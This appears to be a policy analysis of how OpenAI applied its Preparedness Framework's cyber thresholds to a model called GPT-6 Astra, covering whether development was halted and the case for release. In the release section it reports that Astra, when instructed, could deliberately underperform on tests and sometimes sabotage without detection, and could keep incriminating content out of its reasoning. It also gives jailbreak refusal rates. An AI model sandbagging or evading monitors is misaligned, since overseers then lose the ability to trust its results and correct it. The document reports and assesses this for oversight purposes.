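"Hardened" evidently meant a product with strong built-in protections. That fits a threshold about exploits, but it leaves out the defences of a well-run hospital network. A new kind of end-to-end attack would also meet the threshold, and is closer to what attacking such a network would involve, but the announcement included no evidence of one. Astra succeeded on the AI Security Institute's hardest range three months later.

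OpenAI's summary of the threshold is looser than the original. In the summary, Astra can exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That wording allows an expert to pick the target, restart a stalled run and check the result, all of which count as human intervention, which the original excludes. The summary also leaves out the phrase about severity levels and the word "critical".

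OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, from late 2025, described High models as able to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions. That description already sounds like the Critical level. If a High model can do this, the two levels differ mainly in how many systems a model can break and how little human help it needs. The published evidence about Astra is thinnest on those two points.

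OpenAI may still have classified the model correctly. The framework allows "holistic judgment" based on all the available evidence, and the company may have had reason to keep some of that evidence secret. Given the doubts, OpenAI also chose the more cautious classification. But a company that wanted to avoid the obligations of the Critical level could have argued that three products are not many, and used the same wording to reach the opposite conclusion.

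### Did OpenAI halt development?

Under the framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had already paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after other models it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July. The table shows what happened to work on Astra and its successors once OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability.

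| Date in 2026 | Paused or held back | Continued or restarted |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security controls | Work on Astra that met them |
| 18 August | A significant number of Astra workloads, and OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Some training and testing of Astra, and smaller-scale training |
| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | A large frontier training run that OpenAI had paused earlier |

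The entries for 18 August come from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Development slowed a great deal but never stopped completely. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to "slow down" until it had the right safeguards. That is a fair description of what the company did, but the framework's wording is stronger.

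OpenAI's posts on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not discuss the word "halt", so any argument that it complied has to rest on what it did and on its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The *System Card* says that the framework requires safeguards even for internal use, and that OpenAI paused any work that lacked them until that work complied. The halt clause applies only until OpenAI has specified suitable controls. On 7 August, the company listed stricter controls, including isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection of the weights and monitoring of all Astra's work as an agent. If that list specified a Critical standard, work that met it could continue.

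OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the computing used to run the monitored models by about 20%. It expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. A complete halt might also have harmed safety, because it could have stopped the tests that showed what Astra could do. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the secured environments first.

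A stricter reading is that "halt" means stop. AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026) interprets OpenAI's rules as requiring stronger safeguards "before development can resume", and reports that much of the work on Astra remained suspended on 18 August. On this reading, OpenAI needs to justify the work that continued. The list of controls came out within about a day of the finding that was supposed to trigger the halt. If publishing such a list is enough to end a halt, the clause does little to restrain a company that already has a list prepared.

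The framework also gives outsiders no way to check whether the controls met a Critical standard, because it describes a High standard in its appendices but leaves the Critical one for later. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it had not published an update when Astra reached that level less than seventeen months later. In 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the Critical threshold as seeming "extremely high", which may help explain why the company had left the requirements for that level unfinished.

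OpenAI's own staff and leaders decide whether its controls are good enough, so it matters who they are. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) mentions a Financial Times report that OpenAI had dissolved its central Preparedness team, which assessed severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity and the framework's other fields report to its head of safety.

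Whether OpenAI complied therefore depends on what "specified" means. It probably met the literal wording of the clause, since specifying a standard requires less than putting it into practice. But people who read the clause in 2025 could reasonably have expected OpenAI to stop development until it had worked out and published what a Critical model requires.

### The case for release

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and on 1 September OpenAI said that Astra's did. The company considered both that malicious people might misuse Astra and that Astra might take harmful actions nobody had authorised.

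To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to get around its refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison probably overstates the improvement because, according to its system card, OpenAI built its fixed set of test prompts to defeat earlier models. Even at a 91.5% refusal rate, an attacker with ten independent prompts of that kind would have about a 59% chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers to check requests separately and places stricter limits on accounts that look risky.

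To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks and tempted them to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions whenever customers use it with tools, and stops activity that looks unauthorised. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage,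 without being detected. AFP had pointed out in August that OpenAI's 2025 research showed that a monitored model can learn to conceal its intentions.

OpenAI saw this behaviour mostly when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules overall. The behaviour still weakens one of the safeguards the release depends on and makes poor scores in future capability tests less reassuring.

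OpenAI did not give the public full access to Astra's cyber capabilities. Its published test results came from a version with fewer restrictions than the public one. OpenAI planned to offer that version first to a small group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue, an access programme for defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the limits would also block some legitimate efforts to fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

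### A framework still under revision

On 18 August, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework, and that it would "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards throughout training and release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) described this as a rewrite of a document that no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

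OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence developers should document before continuing a frontier training run, and said a framework to codify them was still in progress. On 18 November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use and then to public release. Both documents concern how OpenAI contains and checks its models. They do not replace the cyber thresholds of April 2025, which therefore still define cyber danger at the company.

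Critical is the highest of those thresholds, so the label cannot distinguish Astra from a model ten times as capable. OpenAI has also classified GPT-6 Cyber as Critical. In November, the company said it had held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. When two models are both Critical, a decision to release one and hold back the other has to depend on something else, such as how well each behaves or how well its safeguards work. A new framework could add a higher level or make those other standards as explicit as the thresholds.

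### A restriction and a release

Both companies reserved the strongest cyber abilities for selected defenders, although Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without a threshold and OpenAI released Astra after it had crossed OpenAI's highest threshold. They differed mainly in what they gave everyone else. In April, Anthropic did not release any version of Mythos Preview to the public because it was still developing safeguards for models of that kind. OpenAI gave the public a version of Astra with safeguards, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

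OpenAI's threshold led the company to announce a possible danger almost four weeks before the release and to delay valuable work. Outsiders could also compare the company's evidence and conduct with the published threshold, and ask what it meant by "many" or "halt". Critics of Anthropic's decision about Mythos had no cyber threshold to hold the company to. But the decision that Astra was safe to release depended on OpenAI's judgement that its safeguards were good enough, not on the threshold. Anthropic's restriction of Mythos likewise depended on its judgement that the model was too dangerous without such safeguards.

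Under OpenAI's policy, Mythos Preview would almost certainly have reached the High level, since it could find and exploit serious flaws by itself. OpenAI's rules would then have prevented a public release until suitable safeguards were ready, which is roughly what Anthropic decided anyway. A company that interpreted "many" as generously as OpenAI did might even have rated Mythos Critical, because the model had found zero-days in major browsers and operating systems, though its failure against a patched sandbox is evidence against that rating.

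Anthropic's policy would have required the company to publish a discussion of how Astra changed its assessment of risk. The policy had no cyber threshold that Astra could cross and no clause that would have halted the model's development on cyber grounds, so the company's leaders would have decided whether to delay it.
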